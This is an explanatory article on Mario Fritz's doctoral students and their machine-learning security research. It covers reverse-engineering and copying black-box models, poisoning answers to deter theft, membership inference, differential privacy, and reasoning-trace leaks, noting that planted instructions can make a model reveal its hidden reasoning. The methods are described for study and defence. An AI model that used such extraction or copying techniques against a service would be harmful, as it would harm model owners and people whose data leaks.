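# Mario Fritz's doctoral students and their influence on machine learning security research

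## The seven researchers and their training under Fritz

Machine learning security is the study of how people attack, copy, spy on or misuse trained models, and how the models' owners and users can defend themselves. Mario Fritz works in this field at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany, where he has been on the faculty since 2018. He took his doctorate at TU Darmstadt, was a postdoctoral researcher in Berkeley from 2008 to 2010, and worked from 2011 to 2018 at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, also in Saarbrücken, where he led a research group. He is also a professor at Saarland University and coordinates ELSA, an EU-funded research network on secure and safe AI.

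Seven researchers who wrote their doctoral theses under him, four of them with a second supervisor, are:

| Researcher | Institution | Years of the doctorate | Supervisors | Thesis subject | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mateusz Malinowski | Max Planck Institute for Informatics | to June 2017 | Fritz | Answering questions about photographs | Research leadership, Reka |
| Seong Joon Oh | Max Planck Institute for Informatics | to August 2018 | Bernt Schiele; Fritz as co-advisor | Privacy and security effects of manipulating images | Associate professor, KAIST AI, South Korea |
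| Tribhuvanesh Orekondy | Max Planck Institute for Informatics | to December 2020 | Bernt Schiele; Fritz as co-advisor | Leaks of private and confidential information from machine learning | Researcher, Qualcomm AI Research (as of 2021) |
| Apratim Bhattacharyya | Max Planck Institute for Informatics | 2016–2021 | Bernt Schiele and Fritz | Predicting the future of street scenes | Staff researcher, Qualcomm AI Research |
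| Ning Yu | University of Maryland and Max Planck Institute for Informatics | to August 2021 | Larry Davis and Fritz | Image generators, their uses and misuses | Lead research scientist, Netflix |
| Dingfan Chen | CISPA | to April 2024 | Fritz | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Research group leader, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Tübingen |
| Sahar Abdelnabi | CISPA | 2019–2024 | Fritz | Security and misuse of machine learning, especially language models | Principal investigator, ELLIS Institute Tübingen |

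### Sole and shared supervision

Fritz was the sole supervisor of Malinowski, Chen and Abdelnabi. He is the only advisor named in the front matter of Malinowski's *Towards Holistic Machines* (2017). Chen thanks him as supervisor in *Towards Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2023) and mentions the freedom he gave in choosing topics. Abdelnabi took her master's degree with him before she began her doctorate in 2019.

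Bernt Schiele, a computer vision researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, co-supervised three of the other four with Fritz. Oh's thesis, *Image Manipulation against Learned Models* (2018), and Orekondy's, *Understanding and Controlling Leakage in Machine Learning* (2020), list Schiele as advisor and Fritz as co-advisor. Bhattacharyya's, *Long-term Future Prediction under Uncertainty and Multi-modality* (2021), lists both as advisors. These titles are weak evidence of who supervised the students day to day, since Orekondy names Fritz first on a personal website. The fourth, Yu, took a joint doctorate from Maryland and the Max Planck Institute, supervised by Larry Davis at Maryland and Fritz in Germany.

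The students also worked together. Malinowski thanks Oh for proofreading the thesis, and traces an interest in "intuitive physics" (predicting how objects move and collide) to a project with Bhattacharyya. Orekondy and Oh wrote together about leaks from federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data. Chen lists Orekondy and Yu among the collaborators on the doctoral work.

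Three of the seven now lead academic groups. Oh was a professor in Tübingen for four years before moving to KAIST. Chen and Abdelnabi both run groups in Tübingen, where Abdelnabi joined the ELLIS Institute after working at Microsoft. The other four went into industry. Yu works on generative video for film-making at Netflix, according to LA SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics association. Malinowski went first to Google DeepMind, then to the video-generation company Moonvalley as co-founder and chief scientific officer, and then to Reka, a San Francisco laboratory that builds models for robots and other physical systems. Reka (2026) announced its merger with Moonvalley in June.

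### From computer vision to security

Fritz's group began in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. Malinowski defended his thesis in June 2017, and it has no chapter on attacks or privacy. Oh defended in August 2018, and most of that thesis is about attacks or privacy.

The order of Oh's chapters shows how work on privacy led to work on security. The first study covers an ordinary vision problem, recognising people in personal photo collections. A program that does this well also threatens anyone who would rather stay anonymous, so Oh next tests whether blurring or covering a face still protects the person's identity, and finds that it mostly does not. Oh then looks for better disguises, including a faint pattern of pixel changes that makes the recogniser fail. Security researchers already knew such patterns as adversarial examples, and worried that attackers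 might use them to mislead a self-driving car. Oh points out that the two problems have the same mathematical objective, since the user protecting their privacy and the attacker both alter an input to change a model's prediction.

Orekondy's thesis follows a similar progression. It starts with private details in photographs on social networks (name tags, disabilities, credit cards), then moves to what leaks while a model trains, and ends with what leaks through a trained model's answers.

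Fritz's group was already interested in security before he moved to CISPA, a security centre, in 2018, and the move probably strengthened that interest. In *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection*, Oh, Fritz and Schiele (2017) treated the contest between a user and a face recogniser as a game. In the same year, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz presented a "visual privacy advisor", which estimates the privacy risk of a photo before its owner shares it. Schiele, who co-wrote both papers, is a vision researcher.

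Fritz also continued his vision work. In 2018, according to CISPA's list of his publications, he co-wrote one paper on answering "what if" questions about pictures and another on attacking AI agents through a sequence of manipulations. By 2021 he was publishing more on security than on vision. Of the seventeen publications CISPA lists for that year, ten deal with attacks, privacy, or the detection and tracing of generated media. Schiele co-wrote none of those ten but four of the other seven, all about vision or making image classifiers easier to inspect. So after the move, Fritz continued his vision research largely with Schiele, a longtime collaborator, and did the security work with his own students and with colleagues in the field, including Michael Backes and Yang Zhang.

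The thesis reviewers' fields also shifted from computer vision and language toward security and privacy. Malinowski's outside reviewers were Trevor Darrell, who works on computer vision, and Manfred Pinkal, a computational linguist. Oh's included Vitaly Shmatikov, who specializes in security and privacy. Chen's were Antti Honkela and Catuscia Palamidessi, who both do research on privacy.

### Five terms from the security work

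*Black-box access* to a model means being able to send it inputs and read its outputs without seeing its parameters, code or training data. A customer who uploads a photo to a paid recognition service and gets back a list of labels has black-box access to the service's model.

A *threat model* is a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. The owner of that recognition service might plan for a rival who knows nothing of the model's design, can afford 50,000 queries and wants a free copy. Oh's thesis uses the words knowledge, leverage and goal for these parts, and puts them into a formula. Let $T$ be a way of altering the data, chosen from the set $\mathcal{T}$ of alterations within the manipulator's power (the leverage). Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that the target might be, given what the manipulator knows, and let $U(T,f)$ measure how well $T$ serves the goal against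 model $f$. A cautious manipulator solves

$$\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ U(T,f),$$

that is, picks the alteration with the best worst case. Ignorance makes $\mathcal{F}$ larger, and a larger $\mathcal{F}$ can only lower the guaranteed result. This is why an attacker gains from learning about a model before attacking it.

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) is an image generator trained against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the generator's output from real data. After training on portrait photographs, a GAN can produce convincing faces of people who do not exist.

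*Membership inference* means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who can show that a person's scan was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis.

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the output of a computation. In the standard definition, a randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

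$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

If a hospital adds enough random noise to its published statistics to reach $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, including or excluding any one patient changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of about 1.11. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger privacy but usually less accurate results.

Membership inference attacks complement differential privacy in practice, because a proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on how much can leak and a successful attack gives a lower bound. Chen's thesis uses the attacks to find this lower bound when auditing systems that are supposed to protect privacy.

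### Malinowski: questions about photographs

Malinowski worked mainly on getting machines to answer questions about photographs, such as what stands to the left of the lamp. *Towards a Visual Turing Challenge* (2014), which became a chapter of his thesis, discusses the difficulty of scoring such answers, using DAQUAR, a dataset of questions about real indoor scenes. Malinowski describes DAQUAR as the first dataset for question answering about images. In his first method, a vision system turned the picture into a database of facts, and a separate parser turned the question into a formal query on that database. Because vision systems misidentify objects, a Bayesian extension ran the query over several possible interpretations of the scene instead of just one. The scoring also allowed for words with overlapping meanings.

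"Ask Your Neurons" replaced this machinery with a single system. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, processes the picture, and a recurrent network, which handles text one word at a time, processes the question and produces the answer. Both learn together from examples of questions and answers, with no hand-built database in between. Malinowski also collected more human answers, since people disagree about what a picture shows, and tested a version of the system without access to the image. This test matters because a program can often guess the answer from the question alone. Malinowski counts the task, now usually called visual question answering, as the pioneering work of his doctorate. Its only bearing on security is that later systems that combine images and text can also be attacked.

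Two of Malinowski's later papers are closer to security research. At DeepMind in 2018, he and his colleagues studied universal adversarial perturbations, single noise patterns that mislead a classifier when added to almost any image. They treated defence as a game in which one player chooses the classifier and the other chooses the noise, and tested it on three standard image datasets. This was security research proper, but Fritz was not involved. Fritz did co-write IReEn (2021) with Malinowski and Hossein Hajipour, a member of Fritz's group at CISPA. IReEn tries to recover a hidden program from black-box access alone. A neural network proposes candidate programs, the system compares their outputs with the black box's, and the network uses the result to propose better ones. Reverse engineering of this kind is an old concern in computer security. Oh and Orekondy had the same kind of access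 in their work on neural networks, but IReEn produces a short program that a person can read.

### Bhattacharyya: several futures at once

Bhattacharyya, who began the doctorate in 2016, works on prediction where more than one outcome is possible. A pedestrian at the kerb, for example, may cross or wait. A model trained to minimise the average error of a single forecast tends to predict a compromise, such as a person standing halfway into the road, which is unlikely to happen. The thesis covers problems ranging from billiard balls, whose paths follow from the first stroke, to street scenes, where several futures are possible. *Long-Term On-Board Prediction of People in Traffic Scenes Under Uncertainty* (Bhattacharyya, Fritz and Schiele, 2018) makes such forecasts from the viewpoint of a moving car. In a second paper that year, the same three researchers changed how the model is trained. It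 draws many possible futures, and the training objective rewards the best of them, so the others can cover the alternatives. This work concerns road safety and does not involve an attacker.

SampleFix (2021), which Bhattacharyya wrote with Hajipour, Cristian-Alexandru Staicu and Fritz, also samples several answers. A faulty program can usually be repaired in more than one way, and the repaired versions may behave differently, so SampleFix generates a varied set of fixes instead of one. The paper is only loosely related to security. Bugs can make attacks possible, but the paper is about correcting programs rather than finding or fixing vulnerabilities.

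Bhattacharyya's more recent work at Qualcomm includes a 2025 method for detecting hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models produce. Bhattacharyya, the fourth of six authors, lists the paper under the 2026 ICLR conference; Fritz is not an author. The method adds small random disturbances inside the model while it generates several answers to the same question. If the answers vary widely, the model was probably unsure and the statement is suspect. This makes a model more reliable for an honest user but does not defend it against someone trying to deceive it.

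The only clearly security-focused paper on Bhattacharyya's list is "Updates-Leak" (2020), written with Ahmed Salem, Backes, Fritz and Zhang and published at USENIX Security, a leading security conference. Companies often retrain a model as new data comes in. An attacker with black-box access can send the model the same queries before and after an update, then use the differences in its answers to infer, or even partly reconstruct, the data used in the update.

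## Reconstructing and copying models through their answers: Seong Joon Oh and Tribhuvanesh Orekondy

A company that sells predictions usually keeps its model on its own servers and gives customers black-box access. Oh studied how a customer could use the model's answers to recover details of its construction, and Orekondy studied how to use them to make a copy that does the same job.

### Inferring a network's design

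In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), presented at the ICLR conference in 2018, Oh, Max Augustin, Schiele and Fritz treated working out a network's design as an ordinary classification problem. They trained thousands of networks of known design, sent images to them and recorded the outputs. They then trained a second network, the metamodel, to predict the design from the outputs. The metamodel could do the same for an unfamiliar network with only black-box access.

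Most of the experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because a network for it trains in about five minutes, but training 10,000 of them still took 40 days of GPU time. The networks differed in twelve attributes. Eight concerned the architecture, such as the number of layers and whether the network used max-pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each patch. Two concerned the training procedure (the optimisation algorithm and the batch size) and two the training data (how much of MNIST the network saw, and which part). The researchers dropped every network with less than 98% accuracy and combined some of the others into ensembles, which gave them 11,282 models. They trained the metamodel on 5,000 of these and tested it on 1,000 others.

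The method has three variants, which they named after *kennen*, German for "to know". The simplest, kennen-o, sends a fixed set of 100 ordinary digit images and interprets the outputs. By contrast, kennen-i sends one specially made image for each attribute. The image for max-pooling, for example, makes networks with max-pooling answer "1" and networks without it answer "0", and it gives the right verdict 94.8% of the time. The third variant, kennen-io, optimises the images and the metamodel together:

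$$\min_{x^1,\dots,x^n}\ \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\sum_{a=1}^{12}\mathcal{L}\big(m^a_\theta(f(x^1),\dots,f(x^n)),\,y^a\big)\right].$$

Here $f$ ranges over the training networks, $x^1,\dots,x^n$ are the query images, $m^a_\theta$ is the metamodel's prediction for attribute $a$, $y^a$ is the true value, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. In kennen-o the images stay fixed and only $\theta$ changes, while kennen-i has no metamodel and changes only the image. Optimising images requires gradients from the attacker's own training networks, but not from the target.

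| Method | Queries | What the target returns | Average accuracy over the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | nothing | 34.9% |
| kennen-o | 100 | probability of each digit | 73.4% |
| kennen-o | 100 | most likely digit only | 39.5% |
| kennen-i | 1 per attribute | most likely digit only | 52.7% |
| kennen-io | 100 | probability of each digit | 80.1% |

Accuracy varied widely between attributes. Kennen-o used the probabilities to identify the optimisation algorithm 71.8% of the time (33.3% by guessing) and the part of the data that the network had trained on 90.0% of the time (14.3% by guessing). It was hardly better than chance at distinguishing an ensemble from a single network. The most likely digit reveals little because good classifiers nearly always agree on it, but the least likely digit reveals more, and 100 such answers gave an average accuracy of 54.4%.

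A real attacker cannot be sure that the metamodel's training examples resemble the target network, so Oh and colleagues tested it on networks unlike those examples, such as deeper ones or ones trained with a different optimiser. Depending on the difference, kennen-io kept between 70% and 92% of its advantage over chance. The test was fairly easy, because all the networks were still small digit classifiers with the same basic layout.

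In a more realistic test, the researchers used 19 public networks from five architecture families, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After 100 queries, kennen-o identified the right family 90.4% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Knowing the family helps an attacker because adversarial examples made for one network often work on others in the same family. When attackers did not know the family and targeted all five, the network under attack misclassified 82.2% of the images. The rate rose to 85.7% when they targeted the predicted family, and to 86.2% when they knew the true one. The metamodel therefore shrinks the set $\mathcal{F}$ from Oh's thesis, but here that adds only 3.5 percentage points to the misclassification rate, since the uninformed attack already works well.

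### Copying a model's behaviour

Orekondy's attack does not need to know the victim's design. Training a copy of a model on the answers it gives to queries is called functionality stealing, model stealing or model extraction, and the idea was already two years old. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, had copied models hosted by Amazon and the prediction service BigML, using models in their own accounts as victims. Their simplest attack is on logistic regression, which turns $d$ input features $x$ into a probability $p$ such that

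$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+\beta .$$

Each query gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns $w$ and $\beta$, so $d+1$ random queries are almost always enough to recover the model. On Amazon's service, an attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a digit classifier exactly. A different method for decision trees used the confidence values to recognise paths through the tree. The attacks still worked when the confidence values were withheld, although some needed up to 100 times more queries.

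These victims were simple, and solving the equations requires knowing the type of model. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) dropped that assumption. Its attacker does not know the architecture, the training data, or even what the output classes mean. The version published at CVPR 2019, a computer vision conference, credits Tramèr's group with proposing functionality stealing but reports that the earlier method did no better than chance in the paper's own experiments.

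The victim is an image classifier $F_V$ that returns a probability for each of its classes. The attacker can afford $B$ queries and proceeds in two steps:

1. Send $B$ images from any large collection and save the answers. The resulting pairs, $\{(x_i,F_V(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{B}$, form the *transfer set*.
2. Take a network already trained on ImageNet and train it further on the transfer set, so that its probabilities match the victim's. This network, $F_A$, is the copy or "knockoff".

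Orekondy and colleagues built four victim models, which recognise everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and stages of diabetic eye disease. The table gives each copy's accuracy after 60,000 queries with ImageNet photographs and, in brackets, that accuracy as a share of the victim model's.

| Victim's task | Victim | Copy, random queries | Copy, adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 75.4% (0.96) | 76.2% (0.97) |
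| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% (0.89) | 69.7% (0.91) |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% (0.89) | 69.9% (0.93) |
| 5 stages of eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% (0.82) | 44.6% (0.77) |

The bird result is the most surprising, because only two of the 200 species appear among the ImageNet categories. The copy therefore learned to recognise most of the species without a labelled picture of them. A bird classifier given a photograph of a jaguar still has to divide its probability among birds, and how it does so probably carries information about the features it uses.

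An attacker who chooses queries at random wastes many of them on irrelevant images. The adaptive strategy sorts the images into a tree of categories and learns which branches to sample from. It favours images on which the victim is confident. When the attacker's collection has no deliberate overlap with the victim's data, it also rewards variety and images on which the copy still disagrees with the victim. The strategy helped most when the collection included the victim's own training images. The copy of the bird model then needed 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy that random sampling reached with 60,000. With unrelated images the gains were small. For the eye-disease model, the figures show a loss in accuracy with two of the three image collections, although Orekondy and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across the victims. They attribute the poor results on this model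 to its confidence about every image, which left the strategy with little to learn from.

The copy did not need to share the victim's architecture. Copying worked about as well between two common designs, ResNet-34 and VGG-16, as within either one, and more complex networks generally made better copies. Giving customers less detail was a weak defence. In the object test, copies trained on probabilities rounded to two decimals kept 99% of the accuracy of copies trained on the full probabilities. Those trained on the five highest probabilities kept 96%, and those trained on only the top label kept 76–84%.

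Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that estimates facial characteristics. They spent about $30 on queries, not counting computing or their own time, and got a model with 76–82% of the service's accuracy. These figures are less certain than those for the four victim models because the test labels came from the service itself, although the researchers screened them by hand.

Atli and colleagues soon tested the attack. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the attacker as weaker than those in earlier work, meaning that it has less information. According to a survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), they ran the attack on five complex victims and confirmed that it works across architectures, provided that the victim and the copy both start from pretrained networks. This was also the case in Orekondy's four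 main tests. The attacker therefore starts with a network already trained on general images and uses the queries to train it on the victim's specialty.

### Poisoning the answers

Since rounding and truncating the probabilities had failed as defences, Orekondy looked for a change that would do more harm to a stolen copy. Honest customers only read the model's answers, while a thief also trains the copy on them. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) therefore returns false probabilities chosen to push the copy's training in the wrong direction.

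A network learns by repeatedly moving its parameters along a gradient, the direction that most quickly reduces its error. Let $y$ be the victim's true probabilities and $\tilde y$ the altered ones. Let $G$ be the matrix whose rows say how the copy's parameters should change to make each class more likely. Training on $y$ moves the copy in the direction $G^{\top}y$, and training on $\tilde y$ moves it in the direction $G^{\top}\tilde y$. The defender makes the angle between the two as large as possible, within a limit $\varepsilon$ on the total change:

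$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \left\|\frac{G^{\top}\tilde y}{\|G^{\top}\tilde y\|_2}-\frac{G^{\top}y}{\|G^{\top}y\|_2}\right\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\tilde y-y\|_1\le\varepsilon .$$

The defender cannot see the thief's network, so the defence computes $G$ from a randomly initialised stand-in. For each query, it searches the answers that put all the probability on a single class for the one that would mislead the stand-in most, then mixes as much of that answer into the true one as $\varepsilon$ allows.

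On MNIST, the defence cut the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the defended model lost less than one percentage point. On the bird task, the copy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the defended model lost two points. But the defence harms honest users more than these small losses suggest. To bring the MNIST copy below 80%, it changed the probabilities by a total of 0.95, which means moving nearly half of the probability to other classes. If the model was almost certain, the right digit still comes out slightly ahead, so accuracy hardly falls. But a customer who needs to know how sure the model is, for example to decide which cases a person should review, gets a misleading answer.

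Orekondy and colleagues tested several ways around their defence. The most effective was to ignore the probabilities and train on the top label alone. This completely defeated a milder version of the defence, which never changes the top label. Against the full version, the attacker still did nine percentage points worse than without a defence.

Later attackers concentrated on this weakness. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) describes an attack that needs only the labels a model outputs, and reports that it evades Prediction Poisoning on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. One of the tested settings of the defence lowered the defended model's own accuracy from 91.56% to 89.45%. The attack also evaded the defence in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019), which gives wrong answers mainly to queries unlike the model's normal input.

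Other defenders kept Orekondy's approach of interfering with the gradient. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) develops it under the name "gradient redirection" and gives more weight to honest users by guaranteeing that the altered probabilities stay close to the true ones. It also points out that a thief's queries can look just like a customer's. The defence therefore has to run all the time, so every customer receives altered probabilities too.

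### Copying commercial language models

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own. The industry calls this distillation, and it is a form of functionality stealing.

The practice resembles Knockoff Nets but probably does not descend from it. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described distillation in 2015 as a way for a developer to transfer what a large network has learned to a smaller one. Orekondy and colleagues cite that work and treat distillation as a special case of their own problem, one where the attacker already knows the victim's architecture and data. Tramèr's paper, which is also older than Knockoff Nets, described the concern that customers might copy a paid model to avoid its fees. The main novelty of Knockoff Nets, that the queries can be random and unrelated to the victim's task,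 matters less for a chatbot, because the copier knows what the service does and can write prompts for the skills worth copying.

The experiments on image classifiers are still relevant to this problem. A chatbot's text is closer to a top label than to a full set of probabilities, and Orekondy's copies kept most of their accuracy when trained on only the top label. This suggests that a language model company cannot prevent copying just by withholding probabilities. Prediction Poisoning would also be hard to apply to chatbots, because it alters probabilities that most users never see.

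### Oh's later work on language models

Oh has continued to study what a model's outputs reveal, though no longer with Fritz. Oh wrote the two papers below with colleagues at the research company Parameter Lab and elsewhere.

The first is about membership inference. Authors and publishers want to know whether a company trained a language model on their work, and several early methods seemed to detect this. But the tests had compared texts from before the model's training cut-off with later ones, so a method could succeed by separating older texts from newer ones. On a random split of similar texts, the methods did little better than guessing. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, a NAACL 2025 paper, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that the texts in these tests were too short.

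They used Pythia, an openly available language model, and The Pile, a collection whose creators had set some documents aside from training. The method cuts a text into passages that fit into the model and computes ten measures of how predictable each passage is to the model. It combines these into one score per passage, then tests whether the text's scores differ from those of texts known to be outside the training data. A single passage gives a very weak signal, but it adds up over many passages.

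Puerto and colleagues measure success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen one the model was not trained on, so 0.5 is chance. For scientific papers and the larger Pythia model, the AUROC was 0.50 for single sentences, 0.53 for paragraphs, 0.70 for whole papers and 0.94 for collections of 500 papers. It reached 0.84 for collections of Wikipedia articles and 0.71 for collections from the Hacker News forum, but the Hacker News results varied so much between runs that the figure means little.

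The method is more useful to a publisher with a large archive than to the author of one article. At about 14,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, 500 documents contain about seven million tokens. The method also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to the text, and examples of similar texts known to be inside and outside the training data. Many customers of commercial chatbots have neither. The researchers had few documents from outside the training data, so they let the test collections overlap. The 1,000 collections from inside the training data and the 1,000 from outside it are therefore not independent evidence.

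Later work supports the view that single texts are hard to detect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) used an attack that takes much more computation because it requires training many comparison models. It worked on pretrained language models of up to a billion parameters, but in practical settings the equivalent score stayed below 0.7. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, leaves stronger traces. Puerto and colleagues' method succeeded even on single sentences when the model had been fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning.

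Oh's second paper, *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, EMNLP 2025), looks at information that a user gives to a model while using it. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before they answer, and many services hide this trace. The paper tested whether models acting as personal assistants keep private details out of the trace. The main test used 20 invented people, each with 26 pieces of personal information, in eight situations such as booking a restaurant or a doctor's appointment. This gave 4,160 questions about whether to share a particular detail. The prompt told the models to use placeholders such as "name" for private data in their reasoning.

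The models mostly failed to follow this instruction. DeepSeek-R1 complied most often of the eight reasoning models tested, but it used a placeholder in only about 5% of its traces. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of traces contained at least one piece of private data. When the researchers made three of the models reason for six times as long, the final answers withheld private data more often, by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12 points.

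A hidden trace can leak into the visible answer. In one case DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give the user's age to a restaurant, then started reasoning again in the visible answer and stated the age. An attacker can also plant instructions that make a model reveal its trace. Green and colleagues found that removing the private data from the trace afterwards makes the assistant less useful.

The problem persists in newer models. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) extends the study to confidential records about other people. In four families of models, between 3% and 49% of complete replies revealed protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Qwen3 8B leaked in 55% of its answers with reasoning switched off and 42% with it on, but the latter figure rose to 65% when leaks in the reasoning trace were also counted. Again, telling the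 models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

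## Leaks of training data and the tracing of generated media: Dingfan Chen and Ning Yu

Oh's test for whether a text was in the training data uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to the text. An image generator turns random numbers into pictures and doesn't provide such probabilities. Chen and Yu studied what an outsider can still learn from the pictures. Chen looked for traces of the people in the training data, and Yu looked for traces of the model that generated the pictures.

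### Finding training records in a generator

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020) base the attack in *GAN-Leaks* on the premise that a generator can usually reproduce a training record more closely than a similar record from outside the training set, because it learns to imitate its training data. To test a record $x$, such as a photo of a particular person, the attacker looks for the generator's closest imitation of it, $R(x|G_v)$, and measures the distance $L$ between the two. If the distance is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that $x$ was in the training data. For photographs, $L$ combines pixel differences with a measure of how similar the two images look.

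The search depends on the attacker's access:

| What the attacker has | How the attack works |
|---|---|
| Generated samples only | Collect 20,000 samples and take the nearest one |
| Control over the generator's random input | Try different inputs and keep improving the best one, without gradients |
| The generator's parameters | Use gradients to find the best input |
| The discriminator as well | Skip the search and read the discriminator's score for the record |

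The last attack comes from earlier work. Chen and colleagues considered it unrealistic, because developers normally discard the discriminator after training.

Some pictures are easy for any generator to imitate, which misleads the basic test. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second, reference generator $G_r$ on similar data that does not include the record, and subtract its error:

$$L_{\text{cal}}(x)=L\big(x,R(x|G_v)\big)-L\big(x,R(x|G_r)\big).$$

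In an example with invented numbers, a plain portrait has an error of 0.10 on the target generator and 0.09 on the reference, while a portrait with a patterned hat and a busy background has errors of 0.30 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.20, the basic test identifies the plain portrait as the training record. Calibration subtracts the reference error from the target error, which gives scores of 0.01 and −0.15. The second portrait is now the likelier training record, because the target generator reproduces it much better than the reference does.

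The experiments used celebrity faces, intensive-care patient records, and check-in locations of Instagram users in New York. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for an attacker who has only generated samples, before calibration. PGGAN, WGANGP and MEDGAN are types of GAN.

| Data and generator | 512 training records | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, PGGAN | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.51 (20,000) |
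| Patients, WGANGP | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 (8,192) |
| Patients, MEDGAN | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 (8,192) |
| Locations, WGANGP | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 (10,000) |

A generator can memorise a few hundred training records, but with many thousands it has to learn what they have in common. This is a concern for medicine, where datasets are often small. MEDGAN looks safe in the table, but an attacker with access to its parameters reached an AUROC of 0.72 at 512 patients. The table also understates the risk to some of the larger sets, since calibration raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.72 for 2,048 Instagram users and from 0.54 to 0.67 for the WGANGP model of 4,096 patients.

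The attacker's level of access made a large difference for the 20,000 faces. The calibrated attack on PGGAN scored 0.54 when the attacker had only samples, 0.58 with control over the input and 0.68 with the parameters. The older attack on the discriminator scored 0.91. These figures come from an easier version of the test, in which the training set contained every available photo of the people chosen for it.

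Two earlier attacks had shown that GANs leak information about their training data. LOGAN uses the GAN's discriminator or, if the attacker doesn't have it, the discriminator of a new GAN trained on the generated samples. The other, a Monte Carlo attack, counts how many generated samples fall close to the record being tested. When the attacker had only samples, Chen's attack was not clearly better than LOGAN, which scored 0.56 on the PGGAN faces. Chen and colleagues report beating LOGAN on the patient and location data, but in their own figures, LOGAN leads by 0.92 to 0.89 on the WGANGP model of 1,024 patients. Their more important contribution was to test the two middle levels of access, which earlier work on GANs had skipped. These levels are realistic because researchers often publish a generator's parameters.

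### Adding noise where the data can leak

*GAN-Leaks* also tested a defence. Standard differentially private training limits the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise to it. This cut the AUROC of the attack that uses the face generator's parameters from 0.68 to 0.59. But the researchers could add only a little noise before the pictures became unacceptable, so $\varepsilon$ stayed above $10^{10}$, a level at which the formal guarantee is meaningless. Training also took ten times as long.

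Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *GS-WGAN*, found a better place for the noise. Only the discriminator trains on real records, and the owner can delete it afterwards. The generator, which the owner publishes, learns about the records only through the gradients that come back from the discriminator. Its own gradient is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}=\nabla_{G(z)}\mathcal{L}\cdot J_{\theta}G(z).$$

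The first factor describes how the generated image $G(z)$ should change to look more real, and the second describes how the image changes with the generator's parameters $\theta$. Only the first depends on the private data, so GS-WGAN limits and adds noise to that factor alone. Further processing cannot weaken differential privacy, so the same guarantee covers everything the generator does with the noisy result. The discriminator can train without noise.

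A second change reduces the damage from limiting the gradients. With an ordinary GAN, the gradients' length averaged about 12 and varied a lot, so a low limit destroyed much of the information in them. GS-WGAN trains with the Wasserstein loss, which keeps the length close to 1, and sets the limit at 1. It also splits the data into 1,000 parts, each with its own discriminator, and the generator learns from one discriminator at a time, which lowers the privacy loss of each step. An earlier method, G-PATE, also protected only the gradients passed to the generator, but it had to compress them and round them to a few fixed values.

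To measure what privacy costs, the researchers trained a simple neural network on 60,000 generated images and tested it on real ones.

| Training images | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 98% | 88% |
| GAN without privacy | 84% | 77% |
| GS-WGAN, $\varepsilon=10$ | 79% | 65% |
| Best other private method tested | 63% | 56% |

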